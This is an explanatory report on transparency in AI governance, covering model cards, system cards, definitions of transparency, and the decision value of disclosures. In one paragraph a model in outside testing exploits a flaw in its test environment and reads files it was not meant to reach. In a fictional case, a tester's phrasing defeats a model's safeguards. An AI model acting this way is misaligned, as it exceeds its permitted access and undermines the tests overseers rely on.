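# Transparency in AI governance: what is disclosed, to whom, and for what decision

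## Foundation models, the parties around them, and the information at stake

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many different products can build on. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Governments, companies and campaigners all call for more transparency about these models, but they often want different information disclosed to different people. To tell these demands apart, readers need to know something about how a foundation model is made and who is involved along the way.

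Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the common base for many more specialised ones. The word also carried a warning that products inherit the defects of the model beneath them, as a building inherits the weaknesses of its foundation. The group added that nobody could yet say whether these models were trustworthy foundations.

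Older AI systems mostly did one job. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023) gives the example of a bank's model for predicting loan defaults, which could not also be used as a customer chatbot. "General-purpose AI", the usual term in European law, means much the same as "foundation model". A "frontier model" is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. There is no agreed test for which models count as frontier models, so laws usually rely on training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which can at least be measured.

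### From data to people

The chain begins with the people who write the articles, take the photographs and publish the code that end up as training data. Developers and their contractors collect this material, remove duplicates and filter it. Their choices affect what the model can later do. For example, filtering can keep a model from learning dangerous information about biological threats, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

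The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer runs the data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond well. Post-training makes it usable through further training on chosen examples and feedback that rewards good answers. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Some tests use standard question sets. In others, called red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

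A finished model is distinct from the products built with it. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The developer may first use a new model inside the company, or use it only there, which is called internal deployment. It may also release the model to others. It can keep the model on machines it controls and give customers access over the internet through a programming interface (an API). Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, but it cannot recall them afterwards.

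Other organisations then build on the model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) lists some early uses of OpenAI's GPT-4: fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, an internal chatbot at the bank Morgan Stanley, a tutor at Khan Academy, and a project to preserve the Icelandic language. People are also at the end of this chain, and many of them never chose the model. When fraud-detection software wrongly blocks a card payment, the shopper may not know that a foundation model was involved.

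### The developer and the four recipients

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. Four groups want information from it. The public includes users, people the model affects who don't use it, and the journalists and campaign groups who speak for them. Regulators are the public bodies that write and enforce rules. Researchers and independent evaluators study or test models without working for the developer. Downstream deployers build on or use somebody else's model, and European law distinguishes the "downstream provider", who builds a system, from the "deployer", who uses it. One body can belong to two of these groups. A government that buys an AI service is a customer as well as a regulator, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that it needs information to check its purchase.

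All four know far less than the developer. The developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up during training, and how the model did on tests that nobody outside has seen. Outsiders can rarely find these things out, because repeating the work is too expensive. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Leading companies also run internal models more capable than anything they sell, so outside testers may be studying older technology.

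Regulators have legal powers that the other parties lack, but they may be unable to use them on internal models. A regulator needs facts about a model's training compute, capabilities and use to show that the model falls under its authority. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), it often cannot compel a company to disclose those facts until it has shown that authority.

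Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. They have trade secrets to protect, and a detailed account of a model's safeguards can help someone break them. But they can also withhold information to hide things, such as the use of copyrighted work without a licence, and outsiders have trouble telling which reason applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, argues that the information that does become public is often misleading. It also argues that information from inside the companies will matter more over time, partly because developers may publish less as criminals and states learn to misuse what they read.

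Developers also have limited knowledge of how their models behave in use. Tests before release predict real-world behaviour poorly, and once hundreds of products rest on one model, the developer has trouble following what they all do. A hospital that uses one of these products may know more about its failures than the company that trained the model. Developers therefore have to get some of the information people want from them from those who build and use the products before they can disclose it.

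### What a developer can disclose

A disclosure gives a specified recipient specified information about a subject, in a particular form and at a particular time. Arguments about transparency go wrong when the two sides make different assumptions about these elements without saying so.

The subject of a disclosure is commonly classified by its place in the supply chain. Bommasani and colleagues, whose index scores developers on what they make public, use three categories: "upstream" matters (data, labour, compute), the model itself, and "downstream" use and effects. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the upstream items include the size of the training data and the name of the compute provider. The model items include risk tests before release and measures against theft of the model. The downstream items include permitted and prohibited users and coordination with governments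 after release.

The form matters as much. Most disclosure comes as documents, and three kinds recur in law and company practice.

- A **model card** is a short record that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed one to two pages on what the model is for, what it is not for, and how well it performs for different groups of people.
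- A **system card** covers the model together with the safeguards and software around it, since, as *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) explains, companies that build a model into their systems need to judge its risks in that setting.
- A **safety framework** is a developer's written policy on severe risks. It usually consists of if-then commitments: if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, say, then the company will add specified security and monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

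In practice the first two have merged and grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The two products have identical weights but different safeguards, so a card about the model alone could not distinguish them. The card's chapter on cyberattacks takes up 14 pages, while the sources of the training data get one paragraph, which mentions public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. This imbalance is not new, since Mitchell and colleagues already conceded in their template that developers might be unable to describe training data. Not all developers give safety as much space as Anthropic does. Across 100 model cards examined for the *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), technical categories were present more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones were often present less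 than half the time.

A disclosure can also be a single number. Numbers are easy to compare, but the comparison is easy to misread and of little use unless readers know how each number was produced. For example, Google reported its Gemini model's score on a well-known exam for language models beside GPT-4's, but Gemini was given 32 worked examples and wrote out its reasoning, while GPT-4 was given five examples and did not write out its reasoning.

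An incident notice reports something that went wrong. Anthropic's card contains a small one. During outside testing, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment and read files it was not supposed to reach. Finally, the developer can give someone access to inspect or test the data, the model or the staff's work directly. Unlike the other forms, access lets the recipient ask questions that the developer did not think of or would rather not answer.

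Some disclosure duties begin before a model exists. New York's law on frontier models requires large developers to file a statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate one there, and to renew it every two years. Model cards and system cards appear at release. Other disclosures recur, such as the confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use that California's law requires every quarter. Incident notices are sent when incidents occur. Timing affects what a recipient can do with the information. A regulator who learns of a danger before release may be able to prevent it, but a month after release is left managing the consequences, especially if the weights are already on the internet.

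### From platform reports to model reports

Much current thinking about disclosure for foundation models comes from an earlier industry. In 2010 Google began to publish figures on how often governments asked it to remove content or hand over user information. The first report showed more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions. Other companies followed, many after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013 and users wanted to know what their providers had been handing over. Six internet and telecommunications companies published such transparency reports in 2012, more than 60 in 2015, and 88 by 2021. New voluntary reporting by the big platforms then fell steeply.

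The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish transparency reports, and the first round revealed details that companies would probably not have volunteered. The social network X had more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, but no more than two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and four other languages.

In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers adopt the platforms' practice of transparency reporting while the AI industry was young, before scandals forced them to. They took three features from the better platform reports: everything in one place, a fixed structure, and enough context for a lay reader. They added three that platform reports generally lacked: someone other than the company should decide what goes in, all companies should report the same items in the same way,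 and each figure should come with the method behind it. The reports would cover the 100 items of their transparency index. A developer that would not answer an item should still list it, mark it as unanswered and, if possible, give the reason.

They also compared those 100 items with what six government policies asked for as of February 2024, and noted who would receive the information.

| Policy | Recipients | Items matched, of 100 |
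|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public, firms, government | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | Public | 20 |
| G7 code of conduct | Public | 12 |
| Canadian code of conduct | Public, firms | 9 |
| White House voluntary commitments | Public | 7 |
| US executive order on AI | Government | 5 |

More than half of the items, 57, appeared in none of the six policies. That count overstates the policies' shortcomings, because the index is one group's list and a policy can sensibly leave out information its recipients don't need. The recipients, shown in the middle column, matter as much as the items. Four of the policies named a single recipient, and the executive order sent its information only to the government. None of the six named researchers as a recipient.

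Platforms rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the figures in their reports, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged. Their proposal left this weakness largely in place, because a company can fill in every field of a standard form and still get the answers wrong.

### A fictional case

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has finished training a new model and plans to start selling access to it in six weeks. Its engineers already use the model every day, and its security team has written a sixty-page internal report on whether the model can break into computer systems.

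The team tested the model on twenty mock company networks, and it took control of seven. Larkfield's previous model had taken control of one. With the public version's safeguards switched on, the new model refused almost every request to attack, until one tester found a way of phrasing requests that got past the safeguards. One appendix to the report gives that phrasing, and another describes three flaws that the model found in widely used software and that the software's makers have not yet fixed. The team admits that it had only nine days, and that a patient attacker with better tools might get further.

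Many people have an interest in this report, including Larkfield's future users and anyone whose bank or power company runs on the kind of network the model broke into. A regulator has to decide whether the release needs its attention. A university group that studies this sort of test doubts that nine days is enough. A software firm wants to build the model into a product for hospitals and will have to answer to them if something goes wrong.

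Larkfield has to decide what to disclose and to whom. It could publish all sixty pages of the report, a paragraph, or just the figure of seven in twenty. It could send the full report to the regulator and nothing to anyone else. It could also invite the university group to run the tests again, before or after the release.

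## Competing definitions of transparency

People who call for AI transparency use at least four definitions of the word. Transparency can be a property of a system, the act of publishing information, a recipient's understanding, or a relation between a system and the questions a particular recipient has about it. People using different definitions would disagree about whether Larkfield, if it published one page that everybody understood, would be more transparent than a company that sent a regulator all sixty pages and told nobody else.

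### A property of the system

Laws and technical standards usually describe transparency as something an AI system has or lacks. The EU's AI Act does this in recital 27, one of the numbered opening paragraphs that explain the law's reasons. As the online guide *Transparency Obligations* quotes it, transparency means developing and using AI systems "in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability". It also means telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers about the system's "capabilities and limitations", and affected people about their rights.

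The recital draws on ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, explains two of the terms. Traceability means that developers document the data, labelling and algorithms behind a system's decisions, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as where to use the system. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's 2026 amendments, points out that recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the binding articles.

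The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The document defines a list of terms that does not include transparency. Its principle on transparency asks those who develop or run AI systems to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". This information should give people a general understanding of AI systems and make them aware when they are dealing with one. It should also help them understand a particular output where feasible, and enable people harmed by an output to challenge it.

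The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "accountable and transparent" among the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework the agency is now revising, defines transparency as how far people who interact with an AI system can get information about it and its outputs, whether or not they know they are dealing with one. In the same text, "meaningful transparency" requires information suited to the recipient's role or knowledge.

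The international standard ISO/IEC *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) defines transparency as "the property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". It sorts that information into four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system itself, the models inside it, and the datasets.

It is odd to call this a property of the system, because by the ISO/IEC definition Larkfield's model becomes more transparent when the company emails its report to a customer, even though the model itself hasn't changed. All four texts describe what people receive or do, but they differ in which people they cover. The NIST definition covers those who interact with a system. EU lawmakers add people affected by it, such as a job applicant who never uses it, and ISO/IEC include regulators and society at large.

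### The act of publishing

Many people equate transparency with publishing information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which academics and policy experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, mostly uses the word this way. It says transparency begins with "requirements on industry to publish information about their systems". The transparency index of Bommasani and colleagues is a checklist based on the same idea. ITI, a trade association of technology companies, prefers a looser definition, "being clear about how an AI system is built, operated, and functions", and treats disclosure as only one form of transparency.

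Anyone can see whether a company has published a document, so lawmakers can require publication and journalists can notice when a document is missing. But a published document can still be useless, so the California group asks for information that is "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable". On a plain reading, information is available if the recipient can get it, shareable if the recipient may pass it on, legible if the recipient can understand it, and verifiable if someone other than the company can establish that it is true. For example, a customer who reads Larkfield's test results under a confidentiality agreement has information that is available but not shareable.

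These conditions seem to conflict with another part of the same report. The group argues that policy should often prioritize public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. But it also accepts that a government agency or a certified auditor may sometimes be the right recipient, "depending on policy intent". A report that only one agency may read is not shareable. The two positions are easiest to reconcile if the four conditions apply only to public disclosure, but disclosure to a regulator would then need a separate test.

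The group also calls transparency "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal". In its view, transparency is a foundation for accountability but often needs outside checks to achieve much. The group discusses the charge of "transparency washing", or pursuing transparency in place of more substantive change. Its answer is to disclose to the public wherever possible and to plan in advance how people will analyse and act on what they learn.

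### A recipient's understanding

A more demanding definition of transparency requires that somebody understand the information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) describes transparency as "making the inner workings of AI systems understandable to stakeholders". *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) sets three conditions. The information must be understandable to its recipient in content, style and level of detail. It must help explain what users see the system do. It must also be honest, which means "true, as comprehensive as necessary, and without intent to deceive".

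EU lawmakers also use this meaning in Recital 72 of the AI Act, which says that high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, should be designed "to enable deployers to understand how the AI system works". A company could keep excellent records, and so do well on traceability under Recital 27, without its customers understanding the system.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) recounts the scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where people receive information they cannot understand or use, and effective transparency, where they receive information they can. The distinction is persuasive but hard to write into law, because a developer controls what it publishes and has much less control over what readers take from it. Whether a model card is effective depends on the reader, since a security engineer may follow a page that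 a hospital manager cannot. Simplifying the text also gives the developer more choice over what to leave out, and a reader who has never seen the original cannot tell whether the omissions matter.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), according to what is known about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the system as a whole follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware it used. A person can have one kind without the others. Knowing the algorithm does not reveal the code, because many different programs can carry out the same algorithm. Even someone who knows the code may not know everything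 about a run. *Contextual Trust* (2023) gives Creel's example of cosmic rays corrupting sensitive detector equipment, where someone may need access to the hardware to discover the problem.

Creel's distinction shows why some demands on developers of foundation models are harder to meet than others. The developers know their training code but have only a limited grasp of the algorithm that the trained model has learned, so they would need to do more research before they could fully provide functional transparency. Someone who received dangerous advice from a chatbot may mainly want run transparency, which would include a record of the conversation, the model version and any hidden instructions. The company that operates the chatbot can keep such a record.

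Even complete transparency in Creel's sense does not guarantee understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) classes their computations as fully transparent in both algorithm and structure, but the proof was too long for a person to survey.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a broader argument against the ideal of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that being able to see a system doesn't guarantee knowing how it works, and that knowing how it works doesn't guarantee being able to govern it, though people often assume both. Most people learn nothing from looking at a file of model weights, even though it is completely visible. A shopper may learn exactly why fraud-detection software blocked a payment without gaining any power over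 the bank that uses it. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) conclude from this critique that a call for transparency has to specify an audience and a question.

### A relation between a system and someone's questions

A system can be transparent to one person and opaque to another, because they need to know different things. Albert Meijer had already used the term "relational transparency" for opening up inner workings for particular observers. Brännström and colleagues turned the idea into a formal test they call answerability, which defines a system as transparent to someone to the degree that its structure makes it possible to answer that person's legitimate questions.

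This definition starts with roles. A role is a type of stakeholder with particular rights or responsibilities, such as a job candidate, a recruiter, or an assessor who hears appeals. A role's legitimate questions are those that a person in the role needs answered to use those rights or meet those responsibilities. A candidate may ask, "What criteria was I assessed against?" An appeals assessor may ask whether the staff followed the official procedure. Most of these questions come from duties that existed before AI, such as the duty to treat applicants equally.

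The next step is to draw the system as a network of sites, which hold information (a CV, an answer, a score), and channels, which turn the information at some sites into information at others. Scoring, for example, is a channel that turns an answer into a score. People or software can operate channels, so one network can cover an entire hiring process. The network can be coarse, showing only that candidates go in and a ranked list comes out, or it can be more detailed, showing filtering, interviewing and scoring as separate steps.

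To define when a network answers a question, Brännström and colleagues borrow from inquisitive semantics, a branch of logic that identifies a question with its possible answers. Each answer i corresponds to the set L(Nᵢ) of networks in which it is true. A system P fully settles the question if its own network falls inside exactly one of these sets, that is, if P ⊆ L(Nᵢ) for exactly one i. If the network rules out some answers but leaves several, it settles the question partly. If the question presupposes something false of the system, the system cannot settle it at all.

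A network of information channels was used to model a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was considering buying. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The network shows that the CV is not used in scoring, because no channel leads from the CV to the score. It does not settle whether scoring is automatic, because it contains three automatic ways of scoring and one manual way, and does not show which applied to a given candidate. It also does not show how the software scores free-text answers, because it represents that step as a single channel with no internal detail.

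A system can contain an answer that a person has no way to reach, so Brännström and colleagues describe two kinds of access for each role: knowledge of how the system works, from documents or training, and a view of what happened in actual cases, from logs or screens. They compare the two to a manual and a set of live gauges, neither of which can replace the other. They call a system transparent to a role only if this access is enough to answer all the role's questions. By this standard, the six factors a candidate can see do not explain a score if a hidden seventh might override them.

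The researchers interviewed the municipality's staff and the tool's provider for more than ten hours before mapping the existing hiring process and the tool. They found that outsourced human evaluators scored a minority of the candidates, and that the output did not show which ones. The software judged each answer separately, while the humans took earlier answers into account, so two identical scores could mean different things without a recruiter having any reason to suspect it.

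They also modelled three ways of using the tool. In the lightest, it collects applications and removes candidates who lack a mandatory qualification, and people assess everyone else. In the middle version, its scores replace the first scores that the recruiter and hiring manager used to give. In the fullest, only the top-ranked candidates reach a human. The software is the same in all three, but a recruiter can verify that candidates were treated equally in the lightest version, only partly in the middle one, and not at all for the candidates whom the fullest version screens out. This difference comes from how the municipality uses the tool, so a model card for the tool could not have shown it.

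Adding AI sometimes made decisions easier to check. Before the tool was introduced, staff made decisions in informal meetings and kept few records, so an appeals assessor could not establish whether they had followed the procedure. Once the tool did the scoring, this could partly be established. After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates humans had scored.

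This is one case, and the three versions model what would happen, since the municipality had not yet installed the tool. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that took part in the study and was paid for the assessment. A good auditor might have found the hidden evaluators without formal logic. The formal method is most useful for comparing designs before anyone builds them and for showing that a single missing record leaves several people's questions unanswered.

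The account's main limit is that it sets aside whether recipients can understand the answers. Brännström and colleagues do this because an answer has to exist before anyone can explain it, and because questions that arise from a person's own duties tend to have answers that the person can follow. The first reason is sound. The second is more convincing for a recruiter than for a regulator reading Larkfield's report, who may need to know whether the model could break into a power company's network and may lack the expertise to judge the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that understanding needs further work. Their method also does not determine which questions are legitimate. One proposal is to treat as legitimate only questions that bear on a decision the recipient has to make.

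### What transparency is not

The most confusion is over how explainability relates to transparency. NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means for the user. Recital 27 of the AI Act instead includes explainability in transparency. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared the proposed Act with research on explainable AI, which develops methods for explaining what models do. They found that the two define transparency and explainability in fundamentally different ways, and argued that the definitions should match so that legal rules lead to suitable technical practice.

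An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. Suppose the recruitment tool had given each candidate an automatically generated explanation of how the software scored their answers. However clear it was, the explanation would have been false for any candidate whose answers a human had scored.

Machine-learning researchers often use "interpretability" differently from NIST, to mean the study of what goes on inside a model. A developer that does excellent work of this kind but publishes none of it will understand its model better, while outsiders learn nothing.

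The California group notes that people often conflate releasing a model's weights with being transparent about the model. Weights let outsiders inspect and test a model in ways that an API does not, and companies that release them have so far disclosed more on average, especially about how they build their models. But weights don't include a description of the training data or the safety tests. The company has to provide that separately, and it may do so only where a law requires it, as the EU's AI Act does for a public summary of training data.

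An audit checks a system or claims about it. Auditors need information to do this, and ISO/IEC list helping auditors assess compliance as one use of transparency. But an auditor may keep the findings private, so a company can undergo a thorough audit and tell the public nothing. A company can also publish a great deal of information that no auditor has examined.

Accountability requires somebody who can demand reasons and impose consequences. According to NIST, "Accountability presupposes transparency", but a company can be transparent without being accountable, for example by openly admitting to a harmful practice and continuing it. Meijer thought transparency could also remove some of the need for accountability. In practice, people often conflate the two. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of people who build multi-agent AI systems, found that they used "transparency"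 partly to mean being able to monitor compliance with privacy rules and justify decisions to outsiders.

### Four hard cases

The definitions agree on easy cases, such as a short, clear and accurate document that anyone can read and check. The table shows how they apply to four harder cases. It uses the NIST wording for transparency as a property of the system, and it lists publication twice, once by itself and once with the four conditions from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

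| Case | Property of the system | Publication | Publication with the four conditions | Understanding | Relation to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with no documentation | Partly | Yes | No: not legible | No, for nearly everyone | Depends on the question |
| A full report filed in secret with a regulator | No | No | No: not shareable | Yes, for a competent regulator | Yes for the regulator, no for others |
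| A 300-page system card that few can follow | Yes | Yes | No: not legible | No, for most readers | Yes, if the answers are in it |
| A true claim that nobody can check | Yes | Yes | No: not verifiable | Yes | Yes, except for people whose job is to check |

Open weights show why it helps to specify what someone wants to know about a model. A researcher can find out whether the model will write malicious software by running it, but a novelist who wants to know whether the developer trained it on her books may learn nothing from the weights, even with expert help. In Creel's terms, the researcher can record every step of a run on her own machine, but she has no record of the developer's training run.

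The definitions differ most over the secret filing. If Larkfield sends the regulator all sixty pages, the regulator learns about the unfixed software flaws and the phrasing that defeats the safeguards, which Larkfield could not safely publish. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) uses the term "qualified transparency" in connection with oversight bodies' mandates under the AI Act. The NIST wording excludes the filing, because a regulator does not normally interact with the system as a user, while the ISO/IEC definition can include it, because regulators are stakeholders. People who value transparency because it lets citizens judge for themselves will say that a secret report is not transparent at all. The relational definition does not overcome this objection, because the public also has legitimate questions that the filing leaves unanswered.

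For most readers, the 300-page card offers what Heald calls nominal transparency. It passes the relational test only because Brännström and colleagues set understanding aside, and this case shows the greatest weakness of that choice. Publishing the card can still help, because the few people who can follow it may include journalists and researchers who can explain it to everyone else. That can't happen when a difficult report goes only to an understaffed regulator.

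Suppose Larkfield truthfully reports that its model took control of seven of the twenty mock networks, but no outsider has access to the model or the networks. Readers can understand the claim, but they could not tell if a dishonest company had published the same figure for a model that took control of fifteen. The honesty condition in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* forbids the lie but gives no one a way to detect it. The relational definition handles the problem only if somebody's role includes asking whether the figure is right. Among the official wordings, recital 27 comes closest to excluding Larkfield's claim, because traceability would leave an inspector some records to examine.

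## The argument that disclosure should serve a decision

Defining transparency leaves open how much of it a law should require. Larkfield's sixty pages contain hundreds of facts, and somebody has to choose who receives which ones. One way to choose is to ask what a recipient would do with each fact. Accountants have worked this way for decades, and some scholars of AI regulation recommend it for AI.

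1. Disclosure has costs.
2. Its benefit comes from what someone then does differently.
3. That requires a recipient with the power, skill and motive to act in time.
4. So a disclosure rule should start from a decision and work back to the facts that could change it.

Disclosure takes time and attention that are easy to underestimate. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) describes a team of some thirty Stanford students who needed more than a year to list the ways US federal agencies use AI. The uses were spread across hundreds of agencies and officials with very different ideas of what counted as AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, points out that politicians and regulators have limited time for AI, so a vague demand for transparency can take attention away from a more careful proposal.

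The strong version of the conclusion is that a disclosure is useful only if it serves an identifiable decision, and the weak version is that disclosure works best when its designers have a decision in mind. A lawmaker who accepts the strong version would strike out every item for which nobody can name a decision, while one who accepts only the weak version would be suspicious of such an item but might keep it. The Center for Democracy & Technology is close to the weak version. Its 2025 comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* asked for recommendations that are specific, serve stated regulatory objectives and rest on "a clear theory of change", meaning an account of how the disclosure would produce a benefit.

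### What a piece of information is worth

The premises about benefit come from decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Alan Washburn, who studied military planning, argues in *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?* that information has no value unless a decision-maker is uncertain and has the power to use it. He gives the example of a commander deciding whether to shoot at a tank that is 90% likely to be an enemy's and whose serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. By the standard mathematical measure of information, learning whether the number is odd or even removes more than twice as much uncertainty as learning whose tank it is (1 bit against 0.469), but only the tank's side matters to the decision. Counting the items that a developer discloses has the same weakness, because a long list may consist largely of facts that don't matter to any decision.

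Decision theorists measure the value of information by comparing how well someone can expect to do with it and without it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites three versions. Robert Schlaifer (1959) used the expected gain in money from learning something before choosing. Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) used the expected gain in utility, a number for how much the person choosing values an outcome. Ronald Howard (1967) used the most the person should pay for the information. All three give the same answer for someone who cares only about the average result in money.

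The formula is easiest to follow when outcomes are losses:

V = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a, s) − Σᵣ p(r) minₐ Σₛ p(s | r) L(a, s)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a possible state of the world, and L(a, s) is the loss from taking that action in that state. The probability of a state is p(s) before the decision-maker reads a report and p(s | r) after they read report *r*. The term before the minus sign is the expected loss from the best choice without a report, and the term after it is the expected loss from the best choice after reading one.

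Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let Larkfield release its model on schedule. The numbers here are invented. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, delaying a safe one causes a loss of 5, and the other two outcomes cause no loss.

Without a report, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10. Delaying it has an expected loss of 0.90 × 5 = 4.5, so the regulator delays.

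Suppose Larkfield must disclose the result of a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 47%, and the regulator still delays. After a clear result, the chance falls to 2.4%. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of 2.4, compared with 4.9 for delaying it, so the regulator allows the release. Dangerous models that pass the test contribute 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2 to the expected loss, and safe models delayed by false alarms contribute 0.90 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.45. The disclosure therefore lowers the expected loss from 4.5 to 2.45, so it is worth 2.05.

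A test that catches only 50% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, does not help this regulator. A clear result lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 5.8%, but releasing the model is the better choice only when that chance is below about 4.8%, the point at which 100 times the chance of danger equals 5 times the chance of safety. The regulator therefore delays release whatever the result. With this rate of false alarms, a test has to catch about 60% of dangerous models to affect the decision.

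The better test is also worth nothing to a regulator with no power to delay. Larkfield releases the model with or without the report, so the expected loss stays at 10. In this example the legal power to delay is worth more than the information, because it would cut the expected loss to 4.5 even if the regulator never saw a test result.

The value also depends on what the recipient believed beforehand. If the regulator had put the chance of danger at 40%, it would have delayed even after a clear result from the better test, so that test too would have had no value. Real regulators have no agreed way to estimate that probability, so the calculation is more useful for showing which questions to ask about a proposed disclosure than for estimating its value.

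### The same report in different hands

Other people face different losses from the same facts. Suppose the software firm that wants to build Larkfield's model into a product for hospitals faces the same 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and the same loss of 100 if it goes ahead with a dangerous model. If it waits when the model is safe, however, it loses 20, because a competitor wins its customers. Without a report, the firm would go ahead, because its expected loss is 10 if it does and 18 if it waits. The table gives the value of three tests to the regulator and to the firm.

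| Test | Value to the regulator | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, with 10% false alarms | 2.05 | 6.20 |
| Catches 50%, with 10% false alarms | 0 | 3.20 |
| Catches 95%, with 30% false alarms | 2.65 | 4.10 |

The test that was useless to the regulator would help the firm, which would go ahead unless warned not to. The two would also prefer different tests, because false alarms are expensive for the firm but tolerable for the regulator. The regulator would choose the test that misses the fewest dangerous models, and the firm would choose the one that catches 80%.

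Sometimes, though, one source of information is better than another whatever the decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a precise definition, under which one experiment is more informative than another if it lets people do at least as well in every decision problem. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent condition, which is that someone with the more informative result could produce the other by adding random noise to it. By this definition, the test that catches 80% of dangerous models is more informative than the one that catches 50%. Neither is more informative than the test that catches 95%, as the disagreement between the regulator and the firm shows. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when there are only two possible states, such as safe and dangerous, the comparison depends on the two kinds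 of error, which here are missed dangers and false alarms.

Blackwell's definition counts against the strong claim. Someone with Larkfield's sixty pages could write the one-page summary from them, but couldn't reconstruct them from the summary. A reader who can skip pages without effort therefore never does worse with the full report, whatever the decision. So the case for leaving facts out has to rest on the burdens of disclosure, which include the reader's time. Disclosing a fact that serves no known decision does no harm if it adds almost nothing to those burdens.

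The mathematics also assumes that readers reason well and that disclosure changes nobody's behaviour, and neither is always true. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and the people they advised made worse decisions as a result.

### Decision-useful information in accounting

Accounting standards apply this argument. The Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB) has adopted the international framework for company accounts, which starts from the decisions that users of the accounts make. AASB's *The objective of general purpose financial reporting* lists these as buying, selling or holding shares and bonds, making or settling loans, and voting on or otherwise influencing what managers do. It identifies the main recipients as investors and lenders who cannot make a company answer their questions directly.

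The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets accounting standards for American companies, uses investors' and lenders' decisions to determine what companies should disclose. Its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) calls information relevant if it is "capable of making a difference in the decisions made by users". Under the framework, standard setters should first identify something about a company that could be useful to its investors and lenders, then the type of information about it that would be most relevant. If that information is unavailable or can't faithfully represent the facts, they should try the next most relevant type.

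Materiality applies the same idea to a single company. An omission or error is material if it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report. A company can leave out an amount too small to matter, though FASB warns that size alone is rarely enough to decide. It also says that no general rule could replace the judgment of people who know the company's circumstances. This leaves the company much discretion, and it may benefit from finding a fact immaterial.

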